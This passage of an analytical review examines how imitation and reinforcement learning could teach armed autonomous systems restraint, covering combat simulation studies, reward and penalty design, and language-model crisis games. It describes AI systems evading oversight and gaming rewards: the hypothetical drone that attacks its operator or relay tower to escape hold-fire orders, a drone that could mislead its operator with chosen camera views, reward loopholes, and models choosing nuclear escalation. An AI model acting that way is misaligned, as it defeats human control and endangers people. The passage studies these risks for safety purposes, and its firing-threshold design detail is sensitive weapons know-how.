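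*A Comparison of Behavior Cloning Methods in Developing Interactive Opposing-Force Agents*, by Lebanoff, Paul and colleagues, came closer to testing restraint. The work, done under a US Army contract, put a simulated shooter in a walled space with 50 enemy and 50 friendly soldiers, all standing still. The demonstrations came from a simple hand-written program that fired if a threat was in front of it, turned towards threats at its sides and otherwise walked about. Networks learned to copy a million of its steps and then trained further with a reward of 1 point for shooting an enemy and −4 for shooting a friend.

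The demonstrations therefore contained many moments when the right action was not to shoot. But the program's rule requires threats to be already identified, so the networks had no doubtful cases to learn from. Lebanoff and colleagues reported a total score but not how often the shooter hit friendly soldiers. In that score, 40 hits on enemies and none on friends count the same as 48 on enemies and 2 on friends. The reward also deducted 10 points for walking into a wall, two and a half times the penalty for shooting a friend.

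The best network chose the same action as the program on 99.6 per cent of unseen steps, which would mean about four mistakes in a run of 1,000 steps. Copying accuracy doesn't show whether those mistakes are harmless turns or shots at friends.

One observation by Lebanoff and colleagues does bear on restraint. The demonstrating program always reloaded when it began to walk forward, and the best network kept this habit through later reward training. They doubt that a network trained on the reward alone would have learned it. If habits taught by example can outlast reward training, a habit of waiting might too. But Lebanoff and colleagues looked at a single network, and they also warn that reward training can make a network forget what it copied.

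*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) combined imitation and rewards from the start. The demonstrations were 20 simulated dogfights flown by a rule-based program, about 30,000 situation-action pairs, and all 20 ended with the opponent shot down. There were no friendly or civilian aircraft. The program held its missile until it had locked on, and the reward included a small penalty for each launch, but both served to avoid wasting the only missile. The main measure of success was the share of encounters that ended in a hit.

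*Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Möbius, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an Airbus-led project that trained a simulated battalion commander for the German army. Rule-based programs served as guides in the first three of twelve levels. The commander could order units to observe, scan, hide or move as well as attack, so it had several ways to hold fire. The paper says the method builds in rules of engagement, but it reports only win rates and how fast the commander learned.

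Möbius and colleagues reduced the weight on copying simple guides to zero over 40 million steps, so that the commander could surpass them. They found that keeping the guidance for longer could lower the win rate. A guide that holds fire when in doubt will sometimes lose a battle that a reckless one would win. Developers who tune the schedule by win rate would therefore tend to remove that guide's caution along with its mistakes, and any remaining restraint would have to come from the reward.

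| Study | Who gave the examples | Hold-fire cases in the examples | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger and colleagues | Real crews, simulated targets | None | Error in time to fire, missile count and launcher |
| Gorton and colleagues | Hand-written scripts | Turning away, with no firing action available | Closeness to the demonstrated flight |
| Lebanoff and colleagues | Hand-written program | Yes, 50 friendly soldiers among 100 | Total score and copying accuracy |
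| Li and colleagues | Rule-based program | None that ended without a shoot-down | Hits and total reward |
| Möbius and colleagues | Rule-based programs | Not reported | Win rate and speed of learning |

None of the five studies measured restraint as such. Three aimed at least partly to make better simulated forces for training or exercises, where the main concern is that the forces behave realistically or fight well. The dogfight and battalion studies aimed at autonomous systems for combat, where restraint matters more, but they also measured success in battle. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) ends with four recommendations for its field, on long-range scenarios, cooperation between aircraft, layered models and common standards, but none on decisions not to fire.

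### Cars that stay stopped

Research on self-driving cars offers better-controlled evidence, although a traffic light is a much clearer signal than a car at a gate. It also shows that a copied policy can become too passive. In 2019 Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described an "inertia problem", in which cars driven by copied policies often failed to start again after stopping.

The cause is how recordings divide up time. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while a computer records ten decisions a second. The recording contains 300 examples of a stationary car staying put and one of it moving off. A policy that never moves off agrees with the driver on 300 of 301 decisions, or 99.7 per cent. Training on average error therefore does little to teach the policy to respond to the light, because a stationary car almost always stays stationary at the next decision.

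A guard robot's records would be even more lopsided. A soldier who makes one decision a second over a six-hour shift and fires twice leaves 21,598 examples of not firing and two of firing. A policy that never fires would match 99.99 per cent of them. It would cause no wrongful engagements but would let every attacker through.

The same armed force's records can contain almost no hold-fire examples or consist almost entirely of them, depending on which parts of the recordings its engineers keep. TNO kept the minutes before each shot. Engineers who kept whole shifts would have the inertia problem instead.

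*FlowDrive* (2025) describes this imbalance in a large public driving dataset, where a million sampled scenarios might include about 350,000 in which the car is stationary and only one of a certain kind of lane change. To correct it, the paper labels each sample by type of scenario, such as merging or stopping for a light, and gives the types different chances of selection during training. A second method groups the recorded paths by shape and draws more often from the rare groups.

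Both remedies favour rare actions, and in most armed encounters the rare action is firing. Suppose engineers have records of 10,000 cars at a checkpoint, with soldiers firing on 20 of them, and follow the standard recipe of giving both actions equal total weight. Each shot then counts about 500 times as much as each hold, which multiplies the learned odds of firing by about 500. The policy will fire on any kind of car that soldiers fired on more than about once in 500 cases. A routine step for improving a driving model would unintentionally produce a reckless weapon from records of cautious soldiers. Engineers who want restraint have to set the weights by the harm of each error, as in cost-sensitive learning, and check by hand which action the software has made more likely.

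### Giving rare actions more weight

*Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (Antonelo, Couto and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that changed only the weights. The researchers recorded a rule-based program as it drove ten routes in a simulated town, braking at red lights and pulling away at green. The recordings lasted 36 minutes and contained 21,287 pairs of situation and action. The networks trained on eight of the ten routes.

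The researchers trained two versions of the same network. The first gave every recorded action equal weight. For the second, they estimated how common each combination of steering and acceleration was in the recordings, then weighted each example by one divided by that estimate. The most common action was driving straight at a steady speed, and the rarest was the short burst of acceleration after a light turned green, so each example of that burst received the most weight.

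After every eight passes through the training data, both versions drove all ten routes, and any infraction, such as running a red light, ended the route. Antonelo and colleagues repeated the training four times. By the end, the weighted version completed every route without an infraction and matched the demonstrator's maximum driving score, while the unweighted version still committed infractions and averaged 81. The weighted version also did better in a second town that neither version had seen in training.

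This is good evidence that a copied policy can ignore a rare but critical action, and that weighting alone can restore it. The weights made the car better at both stopping and moving again when it should, and a weapon needs both abilities too. The network also received the car's speed and its own previous commands as inputs, which tend to make a cloned policy repeat what it just did.

The result is hard to apply to a weapon, though. The network saw a clean overhead map with the state of the lights marked on it, so the car never had to act on an uncertain signal. The demonstrator was a program that always did the same thing at a red light, whereas soldiers disagree with one another. Antonelo and colleagues also compared only two settings, weighted and unweighted, so their experiment does not show how much weight is enough or at what point more weight begins to do harm.

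Parekh and colleagues found that repetition did not fully restore the robot arm's performance. They also describe a case closer to restraint, in which a person teaches a robot to reach a goal while staying out of certain areas. The person might record twice as many moves towards the goal as moves away from the forbidden areas, and ordinary cloning gives every recorded move the same weight.

### The experiment that is missing

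None of the five military studies changed the share of hold-fire examples while keeping everything else the same. Another study may have done so, perhaps a classified one. The experiment would be within reach of any group that already has a combat simulator, and it could work like this:

- Researchers build a simulated checkpoint where the software knows who is in each car, but the sensors often leave real doubt.
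- Two kinds of demonstrator decide what to do. One is a group of soldiers, who will sometimes disagree. The other is a program that fires whenever the probability of an attacker is above 0.8.
- From each set of records, researchers build training sets of equal size in which hold-fire cases make up 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent. In one series they reach these shares by repeating old hold-fire cases, and in another by recording new ones.
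- They train at least ten networks on each set from different random starting points, and save copies throughout training to see whether the effect wears off.
- Every network then faces the same new encounters, with harmless cars, obvious attackers, doubtful cases and vehicles that were absent from the training data.

Such an experiment could refute the theory's prediction that repeating hold-fire cases will make policies copied from the soldiers noticeably more cautious but hardly change those copied from the program, which is always consistent. If both sets of policies became equally cautious, something other than the mix of examples would be responsible, such as an accidental cue in the repeated scenes.

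Researchers would have to report wrongful engagements, missed engagements and over-passivity separately, because a single score can hide an improvement in one that makes another worse. They would also need many encounters. If one mix led to wrongful shots at 1 per cent of harmless cars and another at 0.5 per cent, testers would need about 4,700 harmless cars for each mix to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty, and they can be large. Lebanoff and colleagues ran each method 50 times with varied settings, and one method's scores averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 111.

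The most important comparison is between adding hold-fire cases to the training data and raising the policy's firing threshold, which takes less work. Suppose a policy trained on the original records fires on 4 per cent of harmless cars and misses 5 per cent of attackers, while one trained with more hold-fire cases fires on 1 per cent and misses 12 per cent. If raising the first policy's threshold also produces error rates of 1 and 12 per cent, the extra cases have no advantage over changing the threshold. They are worth adding only if they reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. New hold-fire cases might do this, but repeating existing ones probably won't.

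Lebanoff and colleagues already have most of what a first version of the experiment would need: friendly and enemy soldiers in one space, a program to copy, and a simulator that can distinguish hits on friends from hits on enemies. They would have to make friends and enemies harder to tell apart, vary the mix of training examples, and report hits on friends separately.

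## Simulation experiments on rewards and penalties

Clara Maathuis, of the Open University of the Netherlands, tested whether a program can learn from rewards to judge proportionality, the legal rule that civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the military advantage. Her two 2026 papers, *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* and *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, use the same small simulation. Each attack is rated low, medium or high for civilian injury, civilian death and military advantage, and is marked as damaging civilian objects or not, which gives 54 possible cases. The program answers "proportional" or "disproportional". It gains 10 points if the answer matches an expert rule and loses 10 if it does not.

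The Q-learning paper keeps a table with an estimated value for each answer in each case. After each answer, the program moves the estimate a little towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received and the second term is the discounted value of the best answer in the next case. SARSA uses the same kind of table, but counts the value of the answer that the program actually gives next, which is sometimes a random one. PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, stores a probability for each answer and changes it in small steps. Maathuis ran every method twice, once counting only physical injuries and once adding psychological harm.

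| Method | Accuracy, physical harm only | Accuracy with psychological harm | Reward per episode after levelling off, physical harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 45 to 55 |
| PPO | 100% | 100% | about 52 |
| SARSA | 44% | 41% | about 48 |

SARSA's reward levelled off only 4 points below PPO's. A wrong answer in place of a right one lowers the reward by 20 points, so the gap amounts to one extra mistake every five episodes. SARSA's accuracy was far worse than this gap implies. Under the expert rule, 34 of the 54 cases are proportionate, so a program that approved every attack would score 63 per cent. Maathuis reports that SARSA got most of the proportionate cases right and more than half of the disproportionate ones wrong. If both papers use the same rule, SARSA had about 24 right answers, at least 18 on proportionate attacks, and therefore approved at least 14 of the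 20 attacks it should have rejected.

These results are inconsistent, because a program that is right on 44 per cent of evenly drawn cases loses 1.2 points a case on average and should have a negative total. Maathuis does not explain this, but attributes the low accuracy to too little exploration and to the way SARSA builds its estimates on other estimates. The second cause can seriously impair learning here. Once the program answers most cases correctly, the next case is worth nearly 100 points with γ = 0.9. Wrongly approving an attack then appears to be worth −10 + 90, or 80 points, while a rejection that the program has never tried still has a value of 0. The program keeps approving until random exploration corrects it. But Q-learning has the same weakness and solved both versions. The next case does not depend on the last answer, so a designer could avoid the problem by setting γ to 0.

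Whatever caused SARSA's fault, a developer watching only the reward would have missed it. The fault showed up in a count of right and wrong answers for each kind of attack.

Every test case had also appeared in training, so the perfect scores of the other two methods show that a program can store 54 answers, but not how it would handle a new kind of attack. The expert rule existed before training began, and engineers could have installed it directly. Maathuis acknowledges possible overfitting and leaves noise and missing information to future work.

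The penalty is also the same for approving an unlawful attack as for rejecting a lawful one, so a program in doubt would approve any attack that was more than 50 per cent likely to be proportionate. This did no harm in the experiment because none of its cases involve doubt. To match the gate example's threshold of 0.952, the designer would have to raise the penalty for a wrong approval from 10 points to 390 and leave the other three scores unchanged.

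### A game with harmless creatures

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) uses a much richer world, the survival game Craftax. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights monsters, and each training run lasts a billion steps. In the "No Killing" task, cows, bats and snails are easy food, but the agent loses 10 points for each one it kills. It can also grow and eat plants, so it does not have to kill to survive.

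Singh and colleagues tried three ways of ending an episode. In the first, one kill ends the game. In the second, the fourth kill does. In the third, kills are penalised but never end the game. An agent with no penalty scored 37.1 points and killed harmless creatures in 95 per cent of its episodes. Agents with the penalty scored between 31.5 and 31.9, and even the one whose games never ended early killed in only about 1 per cent of episodes.

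The choice of ending made little difference, probably because the penalty was already large enough to deter killing. Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill brings the agent about 2.5 points, a quarter of the penalty. A penalty of 2 points would have tested the endings properly, since the agent would then have had a reason to kill unless the end of the game deterred it.

The more informative comparison is between agents that had some freedom to kill. One lost a fixed 1 point per kill, a tenth of the usual penalty. Another was limited to an average of half a kill per episode, enforced by a multiplier that adjusted the penalty during training. The last had a budget of one kill per episode. It kept its full game score within that budget, but a second kill cut the score to almost nothing.

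| Training method | Mean score | Episodes with more than one kill | Mean kills in the worst tenth of episodes | Kills per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1 point | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 | 3.0 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 | 1.6 |
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 | 1.7 |

On a chart of mean score against mean kills, all the methods fall on roughly the same curve. Singh and colleagues argue that an agent with a few kills in every episode can look the same on such a chart as one that usually has none but occasionally has many. They therefore report the full distribution of kills per episode, including the share of episodes with any kill and the mean of the worst tenth. They also tested whether the budget agent did better only because it could see its running totals. An agent with the same information but a fixed penalty had much the same worst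 episodes as the ordinary fixed-penalty agent, so the budget agent's advantage came from its objective.

For a weapon, it is useful to report how wrongful shots are spread across patrols as well as the average. Suppose two guard robots each fire ten wrongful shots in a thousand patrols. One fires them on ten separate nights, and the other fires all ten at a wedding convoy in one night. Their averages are equal, but the second robot has a specific fault that its developers can look for, and testers who reported only the average would miss it.

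The table shows limits to the argument. The budget agent and the agent with the average limit killed at almost the same rate overall, so the budget made the creatures as a group no safer. The budget also in effect permits killing. The first kill in an episode reduced that agent's score by only 1 point, and it killed at least once in about half of its episodes (Singh and colleagues give 48 per cent in one place and 56 in another). Raising the budget to two or four kills did not improve the score and made the bad episodes worse. With a budget of zero, the agent practically never killed, and its mean score was 30.9.

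How strict a budget is also depends on what designers count as an episode, since one wrongful shot per deployment is a far stricter limit than one per encounter. As with a limit on the average, a robot can stay within its budget and still make the same mistake every time it meets one kind of vehicle, so testers need to know how wrongful shots are distributed across kinds of situation as well as across episodes.

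Another of the three tasks, "Proportional Force", sounds closer to a weapons decision. The agent loses points if it kills a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away. The task was a poor test because the agent rarely did this even without the penalty. Distance is also a crude measure of threat, as Singh and colleagues concede. Killing a distant archer who is already shooting counts as a pre-emptive strike. All the results come from one game, with three training runs per setting, and one run collapsed in the task about cutting too much wood.

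### What combat simulators leave out

The Craftax agent can always distinguish cows from monsters, so it never has to decide under uncertainty. It does encounter both, however, whereas agents in many combat simulations encounter only enemies.

Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated an attack by 50 explosive drones on three protected zones with four defending weapons. Ten times a second, a learned policy chose which drone each weapon should aim at. The reward was 0 unless a drone hit a zone, and then it was minus the drone's explosive power times the zone's value. Over 500 simulated attacks, the learned policy let through 40.7 per cent of the possible damage, compared with 52.1 per cent for a hand-written rule. It also kept the weapons in use 63 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the rule,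 and Palmas counts this as an improvement.

Every drone in the simulation is hostile. The sensors make errors about a drone's position, size and explosive power, but never about whose it is. A shot at the wrong drone only wastes time, so in the terms of the gate example, L and the firing threshold are both 0. Palmas describes the policy as decision support that ranks threats for a human operator. Any restraint would then have to come from the operator, whose list would contain only targets.

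The policy also cannot choose to aim at nothing. On the study's project page, Palmas (writing as alexpalms) says that the agent learned to "hold fire when interception was unlikely". The network on that page has 200 outputs, one for each pairing of 50 drones and four weapons, and none for "no target". A weapon can fire only after it has locked on, so the policy could avoid a shot by swinging the weapon to another drone first. Doubt about a drone's identity played no part in its choices, and if it did learn to avoid shots this way, it was saving them for better chances.

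The code is public and could be modified slightly to test restraint. Suppose ten of the 50 drones carried medicine, the sensors distinguished them from hostile drones with 80 per cent accuracy (the figure Palmas gives them for size), and each weapon had a 51st option of engaging nothing. Of the drones labelled hostile, 32 would be hostile and 2 harmless, so p is 0.94. Of those labelled harmless, 8 would be of each kind, so p is 0.5. The researchers would then train policies with larger and larger penalties for hitting a medical drone. In theory, the policy will start to spare the drones labelled harmless once L exceeds G, and will stop firing altogether once L is more than 16 times G. In practice the change would be gradual, because drones differ in the damage they can do and the sensors observe them more than once. If a policy kept firing at penalties far above those thresholds, that would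 show that training had not taught it to take the penalty into account.

In some simulators, agents cannot hold fire. Mukherji, Parkar and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents in StarCraft II, a strategy game that researchers also use for military experiments, always shoot when an enemy is in their line of sight. A policy trained there can learn where to move but not when to hold fire. They consider this unrealistic because ammunition is limited and shooting can expose an agent's position, so they built a small war game in which shooting is a separate action. Each agent has three bullets and can move, shoot or do nothing. The game has two opposing teams and no bystanders, and a team can win by eliminating the other side.

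The word "conservative" can also mislead. In 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry that came second and beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It consists of three separately trained policies and a fourth that chooses between them ten times a second. Pope and colleagues call two of the three the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter.

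The aggressive and conservative shooters differ mainly in how distance affects the points they earn for keeping the opponent in their gun sights. The aggressive shooter's multiplier is 4 at 1,000 feet, falls to 2 at 2,900 feet and is 2 at any closer or longer range, while the conservative shooter's is 3 throughout. The aggressive shooter therefore earns more between 1,000 and 1,950 feet and less at all other distances. It learned to go for close, damaging positions that leave it open to a counter-attack, while the conservative shooter learned to hold on to a scoring position even if it scored slowly.

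A small change in a reward can thus noticeably change how a policy handles risk, which is encouraging for training caution, but the risk here is to the aircraft itself. Neither policy can decline to shoot, because the simulation has no trigger. Damage builds up automatically while the opponent is between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within a narrow cone in front of the nose. There is one opponent, which is always hostile, and the policies receive its position without error.

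Developers could add restraint to this design by training a fourth specialist that shadows, warns or turns away, and leaving the others unchanged. But the policy that chooses between specialists learns from its own reward. In Pope and colleagues' version, the largest terms in that reward are points for having the opponent in the sights and penalties for being in the opponent's, so the policy would pick the restrained specialist only when doing so helped it get a better shot.

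Pope and colleagues also noticed that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics chips, by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, the differences grew enough to turn some of the agent's wins into losses. They dealt with this by cutting the outputs to a fixed number of decimal places before using them. An armed policy near its firing threshold could likewise hold fire on the computer that trained it but shoot when run on the vehicle's computer.

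### Rewards that favour doing nothing

Designers can also reward a system for doing nothing. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) did this with an agent that responds to cyber attacks on an unmanned ground vehicle, a model that Ukraine uses to evacuate casualties and clear routes. The agent controls no weapon, but it can switch components such as the brake or the generator on and off, or do nothing.

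While the vehicle is driving, the agent earns 1 point per step, gains another for doing nothing and loses 10 for any other action. Once the vehicle has stopped, the agent loses 1 point per step and another if it does nothing. It earns 50 points if the vehicle arrives and loses 10 if time runs out. So it gets a bonus for inaction only when nothing is wrong. Counting only the immediate points, a needless action leaves the agent 11 points worse off than doing nothing, while failing to act when the vehicle has stopped leaves it 1 point worse off than acting.

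At the gate, designers could copy this by giving the robot 2 points for each harmless car it spares, since the simulator records who is in each car. The firing threshold would rise only from 0.952 to 0.953 (102/107). The bonus for every encounter without a shot raised it to 0.971, mostly because the robot also earned that bonus when an attacker got through. A bonus given only for sparing harmless cars avoids rewarding that failure, and for the same reason it adds little that a larger penalty would not.

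The agent was always told whether the vehicle had stopped, and Madsen and colleagues assumed that another system detects the attacks. Both of their learning methods beat random choices in the simple simulator, but the trained agents still used on average about 1,590 to 1,610 of the 1,800 steps allowed for a route of 800 steps, and about 1,740 to 1,760 in a version with more components. On the real vehicle, the ride was jerky because attacks braked it and the agent released it again. Madsen and colleagues did not report how often the agent interfered when it should have done nothing, which would show whether the bonus worked.

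Putting too much weight on caution produces a system that does nothing useful. Recent experiments, mostly with language models and none with weapons, show several ways this can happen.

In the simplest case, agents receive penalties but no rewards. In *RLVP* (2026), agents that were penalised for breaking rules but not rewarded for finishing the task ended with zero success in every training run. *RLVP* calls this the inaction trap and recommends making the reward for the outcome the main signal, penalising forbidden acts but never the failure to act, and giving a small credit for the approved behaviour. For the gate robot, this would mean 5 points for stopping an attacker, a penalty for firing without a warning, and a credit for warning first. The credit should be given only once per car, or the robot may sound its siren repeatedly to collect points.

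A reward for success does not always stop a model from learning to abstain every time. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies models that can decline to answer and lose points for errors. In one simulation, the model gets one kind of question right 90 per cent of the time and another kind 20 per cent of the time, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5. The best policy would answer 46.9 per cent of the questions, but the trained policy answered none.

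A large penalty creates this problem for the gate robot early in training. If a right answer earns 1 point and easy and hard questions are equally common, answering everything loses about 1.5 points a question, while answering only the easy ones gains 0.45. The policy therefore stops answering before it can tell easy questions from hard ones. The paper's fix applies to what the model reports rather than to a choice to abstain, and it kept 97 per cent of the attainable score. In a weapon, the equivalent would be a policy that reports the probability of a threat, with a separate threshold determining whether the weapon fires.

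Several small penalties can add up to the same effect. *RLNVR* (2025) trained a language model with separate penalties for repetition, lack of variety, empty answers and other faults. Together they outweighed the rewards, and the model began to copy its prompt. Copying seemed safer than writing something new, even though one of the penalties was for that kind of echoing. The model had become too passive and was also exploiting a loophole. The developers restored the balance by cutting the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent, and concluded that the total should not exceed half of a typical reward.

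That rule would be disastrous in a weapon. With 5 points for a correct shot, it would cap the penalty for a wrongful one at 2.5 and put the firing threshold at 0.33. Developers of text generators can use small penalties to cure passivity because a poor sentence usually does little harm. In an armed system, the penalties for errors have to stay large, so developers need other ways to cure passivity, such as starting from a policy that can already tell attackers from families.

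Another proposal never lets reward offset harm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns that if rewards have no upper bound, an agent may always find one large enough to justify breaking a rule. Its agent therefore picks the actions with the fewest expected violations and uses reward only to choose among them. Like a limit on harm that must hold with certainty, this ranking rules out every shot with p below 1, so it too needs a tolerance such as the floor on p.

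A penalty learned from examples can be wrong for cases worse than any in the examples. Singh and colleagues fitted a scoring function to pairs of Craftax episodes, which they labelled using their own written rule that fewer violations are better. For "Proportional Force", no episode in the data contained more than one violation. At a game score of 40, the function rated an episode with one violation at −26.2 and an episode with three at −21.9, so an agent that had already killed once could improve its rating by killing twice more. Agents trained on this function scored about 1.5 points lower and were no safer. The same could happen to a weapon's learned reward if the raters had compared only incidents with one casualty.

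### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known story about a weapon that gets around its penalties describes an event that never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain about a drone that earned points for destroying threats but whose human operator sometimes told it not to. Verdict quotes him as saying that the drone "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* reports that, in his story, the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

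The story spread quickly as a report of a real simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the society added a notice to its website saying Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. TWZ's *artificial intelligence enabled drone went full terminator in air force test* carried the correction as an update beneath its original headline. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

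The story is therefore not evidence of how any trained system has behaved, or of how likely such behaviour is, but its argument about rewards is partly sound. If the drone earns points only for destroying threats, it loses points by obeying an order to hold fire and loses none by removing the source of the order. A penalty for killing the operator would still leave it free to attack the tower. Designers who add penalties one at a time have to think of every such route before the learner finds it.

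A policy can learn such a route only if the simulator contains it. The simulator would have to model the operator and the tower as things a missile can destroy, and orders would have to stop arriving when the tower fell. The drone would also have to try these shots during training, probably by accident, and receive more reward afterwards. None of the combat simulators described above models an operator, so no policy trained in them could learn to attack or obey one.

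The story also assumes that the drone may fire unless someone forbids it, so a drone with no radio link scores more than one with a cautious operator. If the drone instead needed the operator's approval before each shot, and the software blocked the weapon without it, destroying the tower would end its chances to score. The drone could still score more by getting the operator to approve more shots, for example by sending only the camera angles from which a car looks hostile. Its designers would therefore have to check what it shows the operator as well as what it shoots at.

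## Crisis games played by language models

Crisis games offer peaceful options, which most combat simulators lack. Since 2024, several groups have run these games with language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model leads or advises a country in a dispute and chooses among actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear war.

A language model is a learned policy. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, a form of imitation learning with millions of writers as the demonstrators. Most developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. As far as outsiders know, no developer has balanced the text between crises that ended in war and crises that ended in talks. The games therefore show how a policy behaves in a conflict when its developers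 have trained it to be harmless in conversation but not specifically to show restraint in war.

These results apply to weapons only by analogy. A government in a crisis usually has days to choose and can often step back later, and it knows who its opponent is but not what the opponent intends. The robot at the gate has eighteen seconds, does not know who is in the car and cannot take back a shot. A crisis game also has no right answer, so researchers can count violent choices but not wrongful ones. Nobody can say for certain that threatening an invader was a mistake, whereas a simulator can record that a shot hit a family.

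An experiment by Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026), *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, is closer to a trigger decision. A language model commands simulated robots that guard an area against intruders. In each planning cycle, it orders each robot to hold the perimeter, scout, capture or neutralise. Capturing an intruder takes at least two robots, which keep a set distance from it and survive. Neutralising takes one robot, which rams the intruder and is lost. A separate safety filter enforces the distance, but the order to neutralise switches that rule off, so the filter can't stop the ramming if the model gives the order wrongly. Acharya and colleagues set out to show that a model with no special training could plan for such a team, not to measure whether it held back when in doubt.

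### Escalation in the first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight invented nations over 14 days. In each game, copies of one model ran all eight nations, each with a short history and goals loosely based on a real country. Every day, each copy wrote its private reasoning and then chose up to three actions for its nation, plus messages, from a list of 27. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the actions would have real-world consequences. Each of five models played ten games from a neutral start, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyberattack.

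Rivera and colleagues scored a peaceful step such as disarmament at −2, posturing at 4, non-violent escalation at 12, violence at 28 and a nuclear strike at 60. The table gives the results from the neutral start.

| Model | Violent actions, non-nuclear | Nuclear actions | Mean escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
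| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |

All five models escalated early in the game, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount afterwards. They built up their forces although they could have disarmed. In some games, the escalation score rose by more than half in one day.

A model's mean escalation score is a poor guide to its worst behaviour. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4-Base, yet GPT-4-Base ordered about 17 times as many nuclear strikes. Under the study's weights, about half of GPT-3.5's score came from posturing. Testers who ranked the two models by mean score would have judged GPT-4-Base the safer one.

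GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 escalated less, which suggests that training with rewards can add a good deal of restraint to a policy first trained to copy text. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards, because GPT-4-Base also had not learned to follow instructions, and Rivera and colleagues had to leave the record of past actions out of its prompts to fit its shorter text limit.

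### Nuclear crises in 2026

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games at King's College London. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest step any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games.

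GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. Its opponents pressed harder as its restraint became predictable, much as an attacker could exploit a robot known to hold fire. When the scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight against the other models. It never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, but the game's random "accidents" twice escalated its choice to that level from one just below it or several rungs below.

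Payne thinks RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence rather than a prohibition, and that time pressure can overcome that threshold. He calls this a hypothesis because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios, and 21 games is a small sample.

Some of the change is what weighing expected losses would recommend, because a deadline makes holding back worse for a losing player, as the approaching car does for the robot at the gate. The rules also gave no credit for peace, since every game ended with a winner. Designers should be concerned that tests without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look extremely cautious. The obvious protection is a minimum required probability that no deadline can lower, but it has to come from outside such a policy or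 from training that includes deadlines.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found models much less inclined to choose nuclear weapons. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern a crisis between states. In these, the model advises a real nuclear-armed country and picks one of five answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers, whether threat or use, ranged across the eight models from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. No model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, but also most often chose no escalation.

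Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. In one example, Llama 4 threatened conventional force four times and used it once. Testing each situation only once would therefore reveal little about a policy whose answers vary this much. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear answers most often when they advised North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that this may be sound strategy, and their design cannot show whether it is. For three models, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers.

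### Whether the training text tilts the models

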